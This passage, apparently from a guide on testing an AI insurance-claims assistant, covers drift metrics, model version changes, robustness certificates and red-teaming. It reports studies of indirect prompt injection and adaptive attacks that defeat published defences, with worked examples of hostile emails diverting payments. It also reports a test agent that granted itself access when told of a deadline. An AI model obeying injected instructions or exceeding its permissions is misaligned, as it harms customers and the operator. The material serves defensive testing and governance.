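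0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 91% = 94.6%

On 10,000 claims a month, errors rise by 120, from 420 to 540. The assistant is as accurate on scans and on photographs as before, so an engineer who looks for a new fault in the model will find none. ISO/IEC's draft counts this as a robustness concern too. Its example is a speech recogniser intended for equal numbers of men and women but used where 80 per cent of the speakers are men.

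The average of 94.6 per cent also does not show which claimants are affected by the errors. Photographs are now 40 per cent of claims but account for 360 of the 540 wrong decisions. Errors affecting smaller groups are even harder to see in the average. If 200 claims a month are in Polish and the assistant gets 80 per cent of them right instead of 96, overall accuracy falls by only about 0.3 percentage points.

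*Self-Conditioned Positional HNSW for Overlap-Aware Retrieval in Chunked-Document RAG Systems* (2026) includes an audit of how well an industrial system read text in images. The pass rate was 95 per cent for clean chat screenshots, 60 per cent for photographs of labels and receipts, and 45 per cent for handwritten or blurry images. Human reviewers also agreed less about the poor images, so the scores for those images are the least certain.

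A random sample makes small groups hard to test. Out of 1,000 random claims, only about 20 would be in Polish. Even if testers had 50 Polish claims and the assistant got 45 right, its true success rate on such claims could plausibly be from 78 to 97 per cent. Testers have to collect extra claims from small groups, then weight each group by its real share of claims when they calculate overall accuracy.

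### Measuring drift

The insurer knows at once whether a claim arrived as a scan or a photograph, but it may take weeks to learn whether the decision was right. Many companies therefore monitor the inputs. A common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the old share of each category with the new one:

PSI = sum of (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e)

Here e is a category's old (expected) share, a is its new (actual) share, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the rise in photographs, the calculation is:

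| Category | e | a | (a − e) × ln(a ÷ e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.0575 |
| Photographs | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.1386 |
| **PSI** | | | **0.196** |

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives the usual rule of thumb that a value above 0.2 is a significant change. The doubling of photographs would therefore fall just below this threshold. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) quotes another rule, from credit scoring, that sets the threshold at 0.25.

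Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, argues that fixed limits for the population stability index (PSI), such as 0.10 and 0.25, lack statistical justification because the risk of a false alarm depends on the number of categories and the size of the samples. Ba builds on a test by Yurdakul and Naranjo that accounts for both. For samples of n and m claims, the tester multiplies the PSI by nm ÷ (n + m) and compares the result with a limit from the chi-squared distribution. With two categories and a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, that limit is 3.84.

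For two months of 10,000 claims each, the result is about 980, so chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise. For two samples of 30 claims each with the same shares, the result is only 2.9, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

A large insurer has the opposite problem. With 10,000 claims a month, a rise in the share of photographs from 20 to just over 21 per cent would be statistically significant but would add only about seven errors a month. If the insurer monitors 40 features this way, it should expect about two false alarms a month even when nothing has changed. Ba recommends a standard correction for testing many features at once.

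The PSI doesn't include accuracy, so it can't show whether a change does harm. If the share of photographs fell from 40 per cent back to 20, the index would again be 0.196, but the insurer would make 120 fewer errors. If the share stayed at 20 per cent but accuracy on photographs dropped from 91 to 80 per cent, the index would be 0 and the insurer would make 220 more errors. To find these errors, people have to check a sample of decisions in each group. ISO/IEC's draft requires regular tests on data that represent current use, with the same thresholds as before launch and more frequent tests where the risk is higher.

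The PSI also becomes unusable when a category is new. If the insurer starts accepting voice messages, their old share is zero and the PSI becomes infinite. Ba suggests the related Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays finite in such cases.

### When the supplier changes the model

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, studied what happens when a company moves from one version of a commercial model to the next. They asked three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the same 900 public test questions 50 times each. They counted performance on a question as reliably better or worse only if the success rate moved by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test.

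Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, the average score on hard mathematics rose by 7.3 points, but performance got reliably worse on 6 per cent of the questions. On a test of following instructions, the average rose by 1.9 points, but performance got worse on 8.3 per cent of the questions. These percentages come from public test questions, so they won't carry over directly to insurance claims. But an insurer that reads only the supplier's announcement of a higher average cannot tell whether performance got worse on the insurer's most common claims.

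Some of the changes were in format. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 under marking that tolerated small differences in layout. A claims handler would hardly notice such differences, but a payment tool that expects "320.00" may reject a payment entered as "€320".

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends rerunning a fixed set of important cases and past failures whenever the model, the instructions or the main documents change. The invented insurer should include the repair invoice in złoty and the twelve neighbours with the burst pipe in its set.

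A single run of a set of tests can be misleading. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports a small manual trial in which a database function written by Anthropic's Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that the supplier may have silently changed something, but ordinary variation between runs could also have produced this result.

### Running the same claim more than once

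If the assistant succeeds on 90 per cent of runs and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent.

Suppose instead that the assistant fails on the same one in ten claims every time and gets the rest right. Its success rate on a single run is still 90 per cent, but 90 per cent of claims also succeed eight times in a row. Testers who run every claim only once can't tell this assistant from one that fails at random. The difference matters to the insurer because, if the same claims always fail, it can look for what they have in common and send such claims to staff. It can't do that if any claim may fail at random.

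The insurer normally decides each claim once, but customers can resubmit. If the assistant correctly refuses an ineligible claim in 90 per cent of independent runs, someone who submits it eight times has a 57 per cent chance of getting paid at least once.

Testers often use a limited number of runs to estimate how likely a system is to succeed several times in a row. For k successes in a row, *AgentWorld* (2026) divides the number of ways to choose k runs from the successful ones by the number of ways to choose k from all of them. With eight successes in ten runs, this gives 2.2 per cent for eight in a row, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight successive users are satisfied. That puts too much weight on ten runs, since nine successes would have given 20 per cent and ten would have given 100. Raising the observed success rate of 0.8 to the eighth power gives 17 per cent. Testers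 need many more than ten runs to make a promise about eight in a row.

The most thorough recent study is by Rabanser and colleagues, who also proposed the robustness ratio. They tested 15 models, released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents on two sets of tasks. One set, GAIA, contains 165 general research and office tasks. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, including refunds and changed bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

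The researchers ran each task five times, with the models' randomness set to zero where possible. They also reworded each task five ways, gave each tool call a 20 per cent chance of failing, and changed names and data formats in the tools. They measured consistency by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of successful runs, and averaging the results. A task that succeeds or fails all five times scores 1, while one that succeeds four times scores 0.36.

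Consistency was low for all the models. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but overall reliability improved only slightly. Most models handled failing tools and changed formats well, but many were still sensitive to rewording, and an insurer's customers word their requests differently every day. In the customer service tasks, the most common rule violations were wrong charges and refunds. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* also shows that every model solved substantially more tasks at least once in several runs than it solved every time.

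The researchers used only 26 customer service tasks and one kind of agent software for each set of tasks. The newest model they tested came out in May 2026, so GPT-5.6 Sol isn't included. In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, they concede that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that reliability may matter less once accuracy is high enough. But even with 99 per cent accuracy, the invented insurer would have 100 wrong decisions a month, and it would still matter whether staff could predict which ones.

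### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Tests show how a system performed on the inputs tested, while a mathematical guarantee of robustness covers every input within a stated range.

One way to obtain such a guarantee is randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues established for image classifiers in 2019. Imagine that the insurer has a small model that labels photographs "damaged" or "undamaged". Software makes many copies of a photograph, adds random noise to each and takes the label that the model gives most often. As *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, if one label is sufficiently more likely than the others, it provably stays the same for any change to the photograph up to a certain size. That size is the certified radius. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) gives the formula for the case of two labels:

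radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the strength of the noise and p is the probability of the winning label under that noise. Φ⁻¹ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If p rises to 0.99, the radius grows to 1.16. If p is 0.5, the model gives a different label half the time, and the radius is zero.

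The radius is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, a radius of 0.64 allows every pixel to change by 0.0064, which is less than two of the usual 256 brightness levels. Tilting a phone slightly can easily change the image by more than the radius allows.

The guarantee also covers only whether the label stays the same, so if the model labels a dented door "undamaged", smoothing may certify the mistake. Because the software estimates p from a limited number of noisy copies, the guarantee holds only with a stated level of confidence.

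Formal methods can remove this statistical uncertainty. ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), a published companion to the draft on statistical tests, describes how engineers write an exact mathematical model of the neural network, state the requirement as a formula, and use software to check whether the network meets it. The check produces a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

Most such proofs are local, meaning that they start from one input. In the standard's example, a network that has correctly recognised a picture of a car must also recognise it at every rotation within 5 degrees. A proof for that picture doesn't extend to other pictures. Global proofs cover all possible inputs, but engineers have to define which inputs are valid. That is feasible for an air-traffic collision-avoidance system, whose inputs have clear meanings, but much harder for photographs. According to the standard, formal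 methods can also have trouble with large systems.

Language models work with a fixed vocabulary, so it isn't clear what adding a little numerical noise to a word would mean, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. Researchers instead mask or replace words and certify that the answer stays the same within a defined range of such changes, as *CluCERT* (2025) does for language models. But a small change to a text can greatly change its meaning, so a stable answer can be wrong. For example, an assistant should not give the same answer to a customer who writes that the garage has repaired the car and one who writes that it has *not*.

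Recent work on agents certifies individual parts of them. *SMSR* (2026) deals with the stored memory an agent draws on to handle new requests, and assumes that an attacker controls only a limited number of entries. The invented assistant's store of settled claims is such a memory, but a certificate for it would not cover the email, the extraction program or the payment. Each step of the assistant's work also feeds its result into the next, so a guarantee for one step may no longer apply at the next. Formal methods would also need the exact parameters of the supplier's model, which commercial suppliers seldom disclose.

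Rabanser and colleagues list as an open question whether small, verifiable components around an agent could provide meaningful guarantees. The insurer can already get a modest one. Because the payment limit is ordinary program code, an engineer can prove that no model output leads to a single payment above 500 euros, though no such proof is possible that 320 euros was the right amount for the burst pipe.

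### From a named group to a measurement

NIST asks for test sets that represent the expected conditions of use, and suggests breaking results down by segments of the data. It also recommends that subject experts help match the tests to those conditions. At the insurer, the head of claims and the governance team name the groups and conditions that matter and explain why. The testers turn each one into a measurement:

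| What the head of claims or governance team names | What the testers do |
|---|---|
| Phone photographs, because the new app encourages them | Photograph 300 scanned claims with ordinary phones and compare the decisions pair by pair |
| Claims in Polish, because the insurer sells a policy to seasonal workers | Collect 200 past claims and report their accuracy separately |
| Storm days, because families may be without a roof | Replay last year's busiest day at full speed and count correct decisions per hour |
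| Claims after a death, because a wrong refusal would be especially hurtful | Run each of 40 past claims ten times and list those with mixed results |
| The supplier's next model version | Run the fixed set of claims repeatedly on both versions and list every claim that got worse |

The testers also need the right answers, which have to come from experienced claims handlers. Two handlers should assess the difficult claims independently. If they disagree about a tenth of them, a score of 93 per cent against one handler's answers may reflect that handler's judgement as much as the assistant's accuracy.

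Some groups are hard to measure because the test data doesn't show who belongs to them. The insurer may want to know whether the assistant treats older customers worse, but the test data may not include ages, and the data protection officer may have good reasons for leaving them out. Testers could use handwritten forms as a rough proxy for age. The governance team should decide whether that is good enough, because otherwise the testers would have to decide, probably without telling anyone.

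The testers should report the results to the governance team separately for each group, with the number of claims behind each percentage. It is a separate decision about risk how low a score may fall before the insurer limits the assistant. The list of groups will also need additions, and the claims department will usually be the first to know when a new group is needed. For example, if customers start sending videos of their flooded cellars, the head of claims should tell the testers before the next monthly check.

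## Testing whether a system holds up under attack

A representative sample of claims is a poor test of how the claims assistant handles attacks, because an attacker who learns that it misreads a certain kind of document can send only documents of that kind. Testers therefore have to look for the worst inputs and record how often those inputs cause harm and how much.

Security specialists have long tested whether ordinary computer systems hold up under attack. In a penetration test, they try to break in with the owner's permission. Red-teaming is a broader term for testing in which people or programs act as attackers. With AI, it usually includes attempts to make a model misbehave without breaking into anything.

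### Permission and scope

Much of what a tester does would be a crime without permission, so the insurer and the testers first agree in writing which systems the testers may attack, between which dates, what they must leave alone, and whom they call if something goes wrong. The CISO can usually authorise attacks on the insurer's own mail server, extraction program and payment tool, but nobody at the insurer can authorise an attack on the supplier's computers. Even sending hostile messages to the model may break the supplier's terms, and the supplier may block the insurer's account during the test, so the insurer should ask the supplier first.

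The safest target is a copy of the assistant with made-up customers and a payment tool that pays into a dummy account. The copy needs the same model version, instructions and permissions as the real system. The payment tool is awkward to copy, but without it the testers can't test whether an attack could cause the harm at the top of the threat model.

The governance team should compare the agreed scope of the test with the shared record of harms. If the record includes customer data reaching a stranger and the scope covers only payments, nobody will test for the leak. The draft standard from CEN/CENELEC has separate clauses on the life-cycle events that trigger testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. The two teams can settle all three before testing starts.

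### What the attacker wants and knows

Testers need a goal that an observer can check. "Manipulate the assistant" is too vague, but "make the payment tool send money on an expired policy" works because the observer can see whether a dummy account received the money.

An attacker's goal can include staying unnoticed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a public competition in which most attacks counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no hint of it. This is realistic for the insurer, because a claims handler who reads a normal-looking reply has no reason to open the log.

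The attacker's knowledge changes the result too. Participants in the competition could see the agent's whole conversation up to the attack and knew which action to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues concede that real attackers usually know less. But real attackers aren't limited to the ten days that testers may have, and some may have inside knowledge from working in the claims department. A test by uninformed outsiders shows how far a stranger would get in the time available. If the insurer can afford only one test, it should give the testers the system's instructions and a description of every safeguard, because it can't count on either staying secret.

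### From the mail server to the payment

Penetration testers can start with the conventional components. They might find an extraction program with a known flaw, a payment key in a file that everyone can read, or a payment tool that accepts orders from any computer in the building. An attacker could use that payment tool to bypass the model, so a better model would not help. Such findings are usually clear-cut, and an engineer can often fix them permanently. A penetration test limited to these components won't show whether a sentence in an invoice can change what the model proposes.

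For the model itself, testers can begin with an automated attack suite, a stored collection of attacks that software runs in bulk. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* describes a well-known one, in which an agent works with tools that sometimes return hostile instructions. The suite measures both how well the agent does its ordinary tasks and how well it resists hijacking. Testers can run a suite overnight after every update, so it is good for finding known weaknesses and sudden deterioration, but it finds little that its makers didn't think of. The insurer would also have to add tests for the harms specific to its business, since a public suite won't contain the insurer's payment rules.

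Human red-teamers are better at finding new attack routes, especially ones that combine several small weaknesses. They might notice that claims handlers skim long attachments and that the standard reply omits the account number, so a diverted payment would probably go unnoticed. Their work is slow and expensive, and depends heavily on who does it. Ten days of testing may produce three serious findings without producing a percentage worth reporting.

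The testers then attack the whole system, because results for a model in one setting may not hold in another. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found few failures when attacks on GPT-5.6 came directly through a chat, but more when they came through tools and external content. VentureBeat reports an even sharper contrast for Claude Opus 4.6. All 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment, but when the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. An assistant that reads insurance claims is not very similar to either setting.

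The rest of the system can also stop an attack that succeeds against the model. Suppose the insurer's testers send 300 hostile emails through the complete assistant. The model proposes the payment the attacker wants in 15 cases. In nine, the software holds the payment because the bank account is new. The other six payments go to accounts already on file and are paid. The model fails in 5 per cent of attempts and the whole system in 2 per cent. The insurer needs both figures because if someone later removes the account check to speed up payments, the system's rate could rise to 5 per cent even though the model hasn't changed.

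### The arithmetic of attack success

The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal:

attack success rate = successful attempts ÷ all attempts

In the invented test, that is 6 ÷ 300, or 2 per cent. With so few successes, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 4 per cent.

An attacker can also try more than once. If every attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 50 is:

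1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64%

If the true success rate per attempt is 1 per cent, an attacker who makes 50 independent attempts has about a 40 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. At a true rate of 4 per cent, the chance is about 87 per cent. A governance team told only that the rate is "2 per cent" may not realise that a patient attacker is more likely than not to succeed.

Independence between attempts is a strong assumption, and published results don't fit it well. Gray Swan, a security firm, tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong attacks. The attacks succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 per cent with ten and 63 per cent with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts were independent and each had a 4.7 per cent chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38 and 99 per cent.

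The likely reason is that some targets are much harder than others. Suppose half the scenarios are impossible to break and the other half break in 4 per cent of attempts. The average is still 2 per cent, but 50 attempts now succeed in only about 43 per cent of scenarios, because repetition does not help with the impossible half.

The formula can also be too optimistic because it leaves out what an attacker learns from failures and what happens after a success. Suppose the insurer's 300 attempts were 30 different attacks, each run ten times, and one attack produced all six successes. Anyone who has that attack succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and 40 claims at 500 euros would bring in about 12,000 euros. The range of 1 to 4 per cent would also be too narrow, since it treats the 300 attempts as independent. The competition data suggest that such reuse is realistic. When Dziemian and colleagues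 reran successful attacks on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models, which were among the more robust.

A system may be vulnerable even if every test attack fails. If the true success rate were 1 per cent, 300 independent attempts would all fail about 5 per cent of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is 0.049. Zero successes in 300 attempts is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 per cent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so the insurer would need about 3,000 failed attempts to bring it down to 0.1 per cent. The limit applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

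The choice of denominator can change the attack success rate several-fold. Competition participants made 271,588 attempts, chose 67,634 of them for judging and succeeded with 8,648. Dziemian and colleagues divide by all attempts, which gives an overall rate of 3.2 per cent, whereas dividing by the judged attempts would give 12.8 per cent. Both calculations are valid, but comparing one supplier's 3 per cent with another's 13 would be worthless if the suppliers had used different denominators.

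Testers also have to decide how to judge whether an attack succeeded. Software can check whether a payment left the account, but deciding whether a reply concealed the attack requires interpretation, and competition organisers used an AI model to score this. AI judges make mistakes, which automated attackers can learn to exploit. The insurer's testers should check the dummy account and the outgoing mail, and have a person confirm every reported success.

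### When the attackers adapt

In January 2025, technical staff at what is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which shows how much a test result depends on the attacker. They tested an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024, in AgentDojo's simulated office, where the agent handles things like email and files. The strongest of the suite's existing attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time.

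They then worked with red-teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on one random group of office tasks and measured them on another, so the attacks couldn't succeed merely by fitting the development tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time against the same model as in the earlier measurement. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which simulate travel booking, workplace chat and banking, so an attacker might not need to know much about the target's surroundings.

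CAISI's staff also looked at five malicious tasks separately, from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57 per cent on one attempt and 80 per cent after 25, but it varied widely between tasks. Running a malicious program was easy to trigger and very damaging. Mass theft of data had a low success rate but would matter more than any number of harmless emails. The insurer should likewise report payments and data leaks separately.

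In October 2025, a larger study by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts written to get forbidden help from a model). The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. The researchers tried several methods, including an adaptive search, in which software proposed an attack and revised it based on the response, and a competition with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. One defence was a model trained to resist injected instructions. The reported success rate of AgentDojo's stored attacks against it was 2 per cent, and the adaptive search raised the rate to 96 per cent.

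As a group, people did better than the software. On 29 scenarios that both had attempted, at least one participant succeeded every time, while the software succeeded in 69 per cent, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The comparison is not quite fair, because hundreds of people might have attempted a scenario that the software attempted once. Of the three participants who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 per cent and the other two did worse than the software. An insurer that hires one red-teamer for a week therefore shouldn't expect the group's 100 per cent success rate.

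Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could fail at all, so they gave the attackers plenty of computing power and, in some cases, detailed feedback that a customer of the insurer would never see. They left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any untrusted text, because attacks on those were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The study is therefore strong evidence against the defences it tested and the way their developers had tested them, but it doesn't show that every safeguard fails.

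In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 participants attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Every model failed against some attacks. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Small differences between models mean little, because participants chose their own targets and a few skilled people had a large influence on the results.

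The researchers then tried successful attacks on other models, which produced the most useful result for anyone building a test suite. Attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time, but none of the sampled attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. If the insurer's suite consists of attacks that once worked on a weak model, the insurer will learn very little from testing a strong model, because it will pass easily.

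### Results from 2026

Newer models resist known attacks much better. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which covers the model's capabilities and safety tests, reports results on a benchmark that builds on this competition. The benchmark contains 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they tended to work on more than one model.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
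|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Anthropic ran this comparison itself. It tested its own models without additional safeguards and tested the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards.

Anthropic tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves its attacks over time. Shade made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 0.56 per cent of attempts against Opus 5 with extended reasoning switched on, down from 7.03 per cent against Opus 4.8. But the successes against Opus 5 were spread over 13 of the 40 scenarios, so the two measures will probably give readers very different impressions of the same test. An additional safeguard, which inspects what tools return before the model acts on it, reduced the figures to 0.18 per cent of attempts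 and four scenarios.

This test was also less adaptive than it may seem, because Shade had developed its attacks against earlier models and Anthropic then used them on Opus 5. The experiment from January 2025 suggests that an attacker who practises on the actual target could do considerably better. Anthropic's earlier system cards included results from a live programme that paid outsiders to attack the newest model, but the programme for Opus 5 was still being set up.

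OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports defender success rather than attack success. On OpenAI's internal tests of indirect prompt injection, defender success rose from 96.23 to 99.79 per cent, which means that attack success fell from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent, about one eighteenth of its earlier level. OpenAI had trained the model against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red evaluations for these tests, so the result may partly reflect the model's familiarity with that attacker's style. For jailbreaks, OpenAI also tested with attackers that it had kept out of training, and reports an improvement there too.

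### What a pass shows

Nasr and colleagues argue that testing against a fixed collection of attacks gives a false sense of security, because developers can train against it, deliberately or not, and real attackers will try something else. They also argue that testing can't prove a defence robust, and that the best evidence is that people tried hard to break it and failed. Anthropic cites their paper in its system card and gives the same warning about fixed datasets.

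Fixed tests are useful because they allow comparison. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* recommends competitions as a way to find new attacks, but also argues that comparative benchmarks can help users judge the models they might adopt. Such benchmarks matter because a more capable model isn't necessarily more robust. An insurer choosing between two suppliers can't commission a large competition for each, and even an imperfect ranking is better than relying on the suppliers' own descriptions.

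*The Attacker Moves Second* shows that a fixed test can rank models correctly and still understate how vulnerable they are. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded against Llama 3.3 70B in 35 per cent of cases, against a version trained to resist prompt injections in 5 per cent, and against GPT-5 Mini in none. Adaptive search raised these rates to 100, 96 and 75 per cent. The order stayed the same, so a buyer who used the fixed test would have picked the most robust of the three, but would have wrongly believed that attacks on it never worked. The fixed test also made the resistance training look very effective, although the training made almost no difference against adaptive search.

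A test can't even rank models once they all score near the maximum. Anthropic has stopped reporting a benchmark from an earlier public challenge because its own models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and OpenAI has dropped two older prompt injection tests for the same reason. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the public challenge, which covered 22 models in spring 2025.

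Fixed tests are more reliable for detecting regressions. If the insurer runs the same 300 attacks after an update and successes rise from 6 to 30, something has become worse, even if the attacks are old. A fall from 6 to 0 is weaker evidence of improvement, because the supplier could have trained its model on very similar attacks.

Another argument is that adaptive tests exaggerate the danger. Anthropic points out that real attackers don't know the exact deployment and that repeated attempts make them easier to catch. Dziemian and colleagues go too far in calling their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single exchange, since more skilled attackers might well do better than the participants did. Still, a test that gives attackers full knowledge and unlimited attempts measures how weak a system is, not how often it will be attacked. For the claims assistant, though, repeated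 attempts are hard to dismiss, since any policyholder can use small claims as trial runs.

News reports can easily overstate a passed test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* refers to a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic made ten attempts in each scenario with its strongest safeguards on. Without those safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios. Zero in 129 is an excellent result, but by the approximation above it is compatible with failure in about 2 per cent of similar scenarios. The result also applies to Anthropic's own product, and an insurer that buys only the model and connects it to its own tools may not get those safeguards.

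The insurer can run a fixed suite after every change to catch regressions, and hire informed, adaptive attackers before launch and whenever the assistant gains a new tool or permission. It can put a good deal of trust in a failure, because it shows that a particular attack works, but how far it can trust a pass depends on how much effort went into the test.

### Evidence, repair and retest

For every successful attack, testers should save the exact email and attachment, the time, the versions and settings, the text the model received, its answer, and every tool call that followed. Otherwise, an engineer may try the attack once, see it fail and close the case. Because the model's answers vary, testers should also record how many times they ran each attack and how often it worked.

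An attack's success rate before the repair determines how many times testers need to repeat it afterwards. The insurer's successful attack worked in six runs out of ten. If the repair made no difference, the chance of five failures in a row would be 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. Five failures are therefore reasonable evidence that this attack no longer works. Random attacks from the whole collection are a much weaker check. If 2 per cent of attacks still succeed, there is a 36 per cent chance that 50 independent attempts will all fail, and the testers would need about 150 failures in a row to reduce that chance to 5 per cent.

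A repair may block only the wording that the testers used, so they should get time to look for variants, with full knowledge of what the engineers changed. If they find a variant that works within an hour, the engineers have fixed only one example of the weakness. Limiting what the payment tool can do may then be more productive than continuing to correct the model.

Testers also need to rerun ordinary claims, because a defence can block legitimate work. Nasr and colleagues measured the share of legitimate tasks that agents completed with each defence. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share fell from 74 to 39 per cent when they added a filter called PIGuard, and adaptive attacks still succeeded 71 per cent of the time. At the insurer, a similar filter might lower the attack success rate but also stop honest requests to change an account, and the claims department would have hundreds more emails to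 answer.

### What the test report must contain

Suppliers present results in ways that are difficult to compare. VentureBeat points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 covered known attacks in a single setting and gave a score where higher is better, whereas Anthropic gave attack success, where lower is better, by attempt and by scenario. The insurer can't change those documents, but it can specify what its own testers must deliver. For the invented test, the essential part fits in a table:

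| What the governance team needs | Entry for the claims assistant |
|---|---|
| Version | Exact versions of the model, instructions and extraction program, with test dates |
| Configuration | Copy of the live system; payment tool on; 500-euro limit and new-account check active |
| Attacker's knowledge and effort | Two specialists for ten days, with the instructions and a list of safeguards |
| Attempts | 30 payment attacks, ten runs each; 6 successes in 300, all from one attack |
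| Harm reached | Six payments, the largest 480 euros; no records disclosed in 100 separate attempts |
| Not tested | Supplier's platform; false claims stored as examples; attacks spread over several emails; documents in Polish |

Each row prevents a particular misunderstanding. Without the row on effort, a reader can't tell ten days of skilled work from an afternoon with a downloaded test suite. Without the details on attempts, a reader would see the 2 per cent but miss the one attack that works most of the time. The 100 failed attempts to obtain records are compatible with a true success rate of about 3 per cent, so a report to the board should not change "no records disclosed" to "records are safe".

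Testers may be reluctant to fill in the last row because a list of omissions can look like an admission of poor work, but the governance team should insist on it. The team can compare the omissions with the shared record of harms, then either pay for more testing or refer the gap to whoever decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The report should also include the attacks, in a restricted appendix, so that another team can repeat the test. When the supplier replaces the model, the version in the first row no longer matches the system in use, and the insurer has no current attack success rate until someone reruns the attacks.

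## Limiting damage and restoring service

The test report on the invented claims assistant lists one attack that usually works, and attacks that nobody has tried may work too. Dziemian and colleagues found attacks that succeeded in 21 of their 41 scenarios and against several model families. They call for defences in the system around the model, since training the model to resist attacks won't be enough. The insurer should therefore design the rest of the system assuming that the model will sometimes follow a planted instruction or get a claim wrong.

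### Permissions and limits

Least privilege means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. The assistant has to read the record of the customer whose claim it is handling and pay into the account on file, but it doesn't need to search all customers or change that account. If ordinary software selects the record and the account, an attachment's instruction to look up another customer will fail.

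A permission can also be temporary. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test agent that was supposed to file requests for access. When a tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was tomorrow, the agent tried to grant the access itself. The article recommends authority for a single action, which works only once and expires if unused. For the insurer, that would mean permission to make one payment on one claim. If the connection broke and the software repeated the request, the payment tool would return the original reference number instead of paying again.

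Least privilege can't remove a permission that the job requires, so an assistant that settles claims must still be able to pay them. Organisations also tend to put off restricting permissions. Help Net Security's *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70 per cent of whom let AI take actions that would have required human approval a year earlier. Only a quarter chose defining what an agent may do as one of their two main controls, making it the least popular answer. An executive at the vendor Illumio said that organisations intend to tighten permissions once they understand the agent better, but rarely do.

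Spending limits restrict the permissions that remain. Suppose the assistant pays out 60,000 euros on an ordinary day. A daily limit of 80,000 euros, enforced by the payment tool, would reduce the largest possible loss in a day from 250,000 to 80,000 euros. An attacker who struck after the day's honest claims had been paid would get at most 20,000. Setting the limit is a decision about risk, and any such limit has weaknesses. An attacker can take 1,000 euros a day for months without reaching it, or use it up by ten in the morning so that honest customers have to wait. A surge of honest claims after a storm can also use it up.

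Rate limits restrict how often something may happen. For example, a limit on claims per policyholder would slow down anyone who submits 20-euro claims for practice. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026) recommends rate limits for both incoming requests and outgoing calls, and a circuit breaker, which stops sending requests to a model supplier whose service has deteriorated.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the tools

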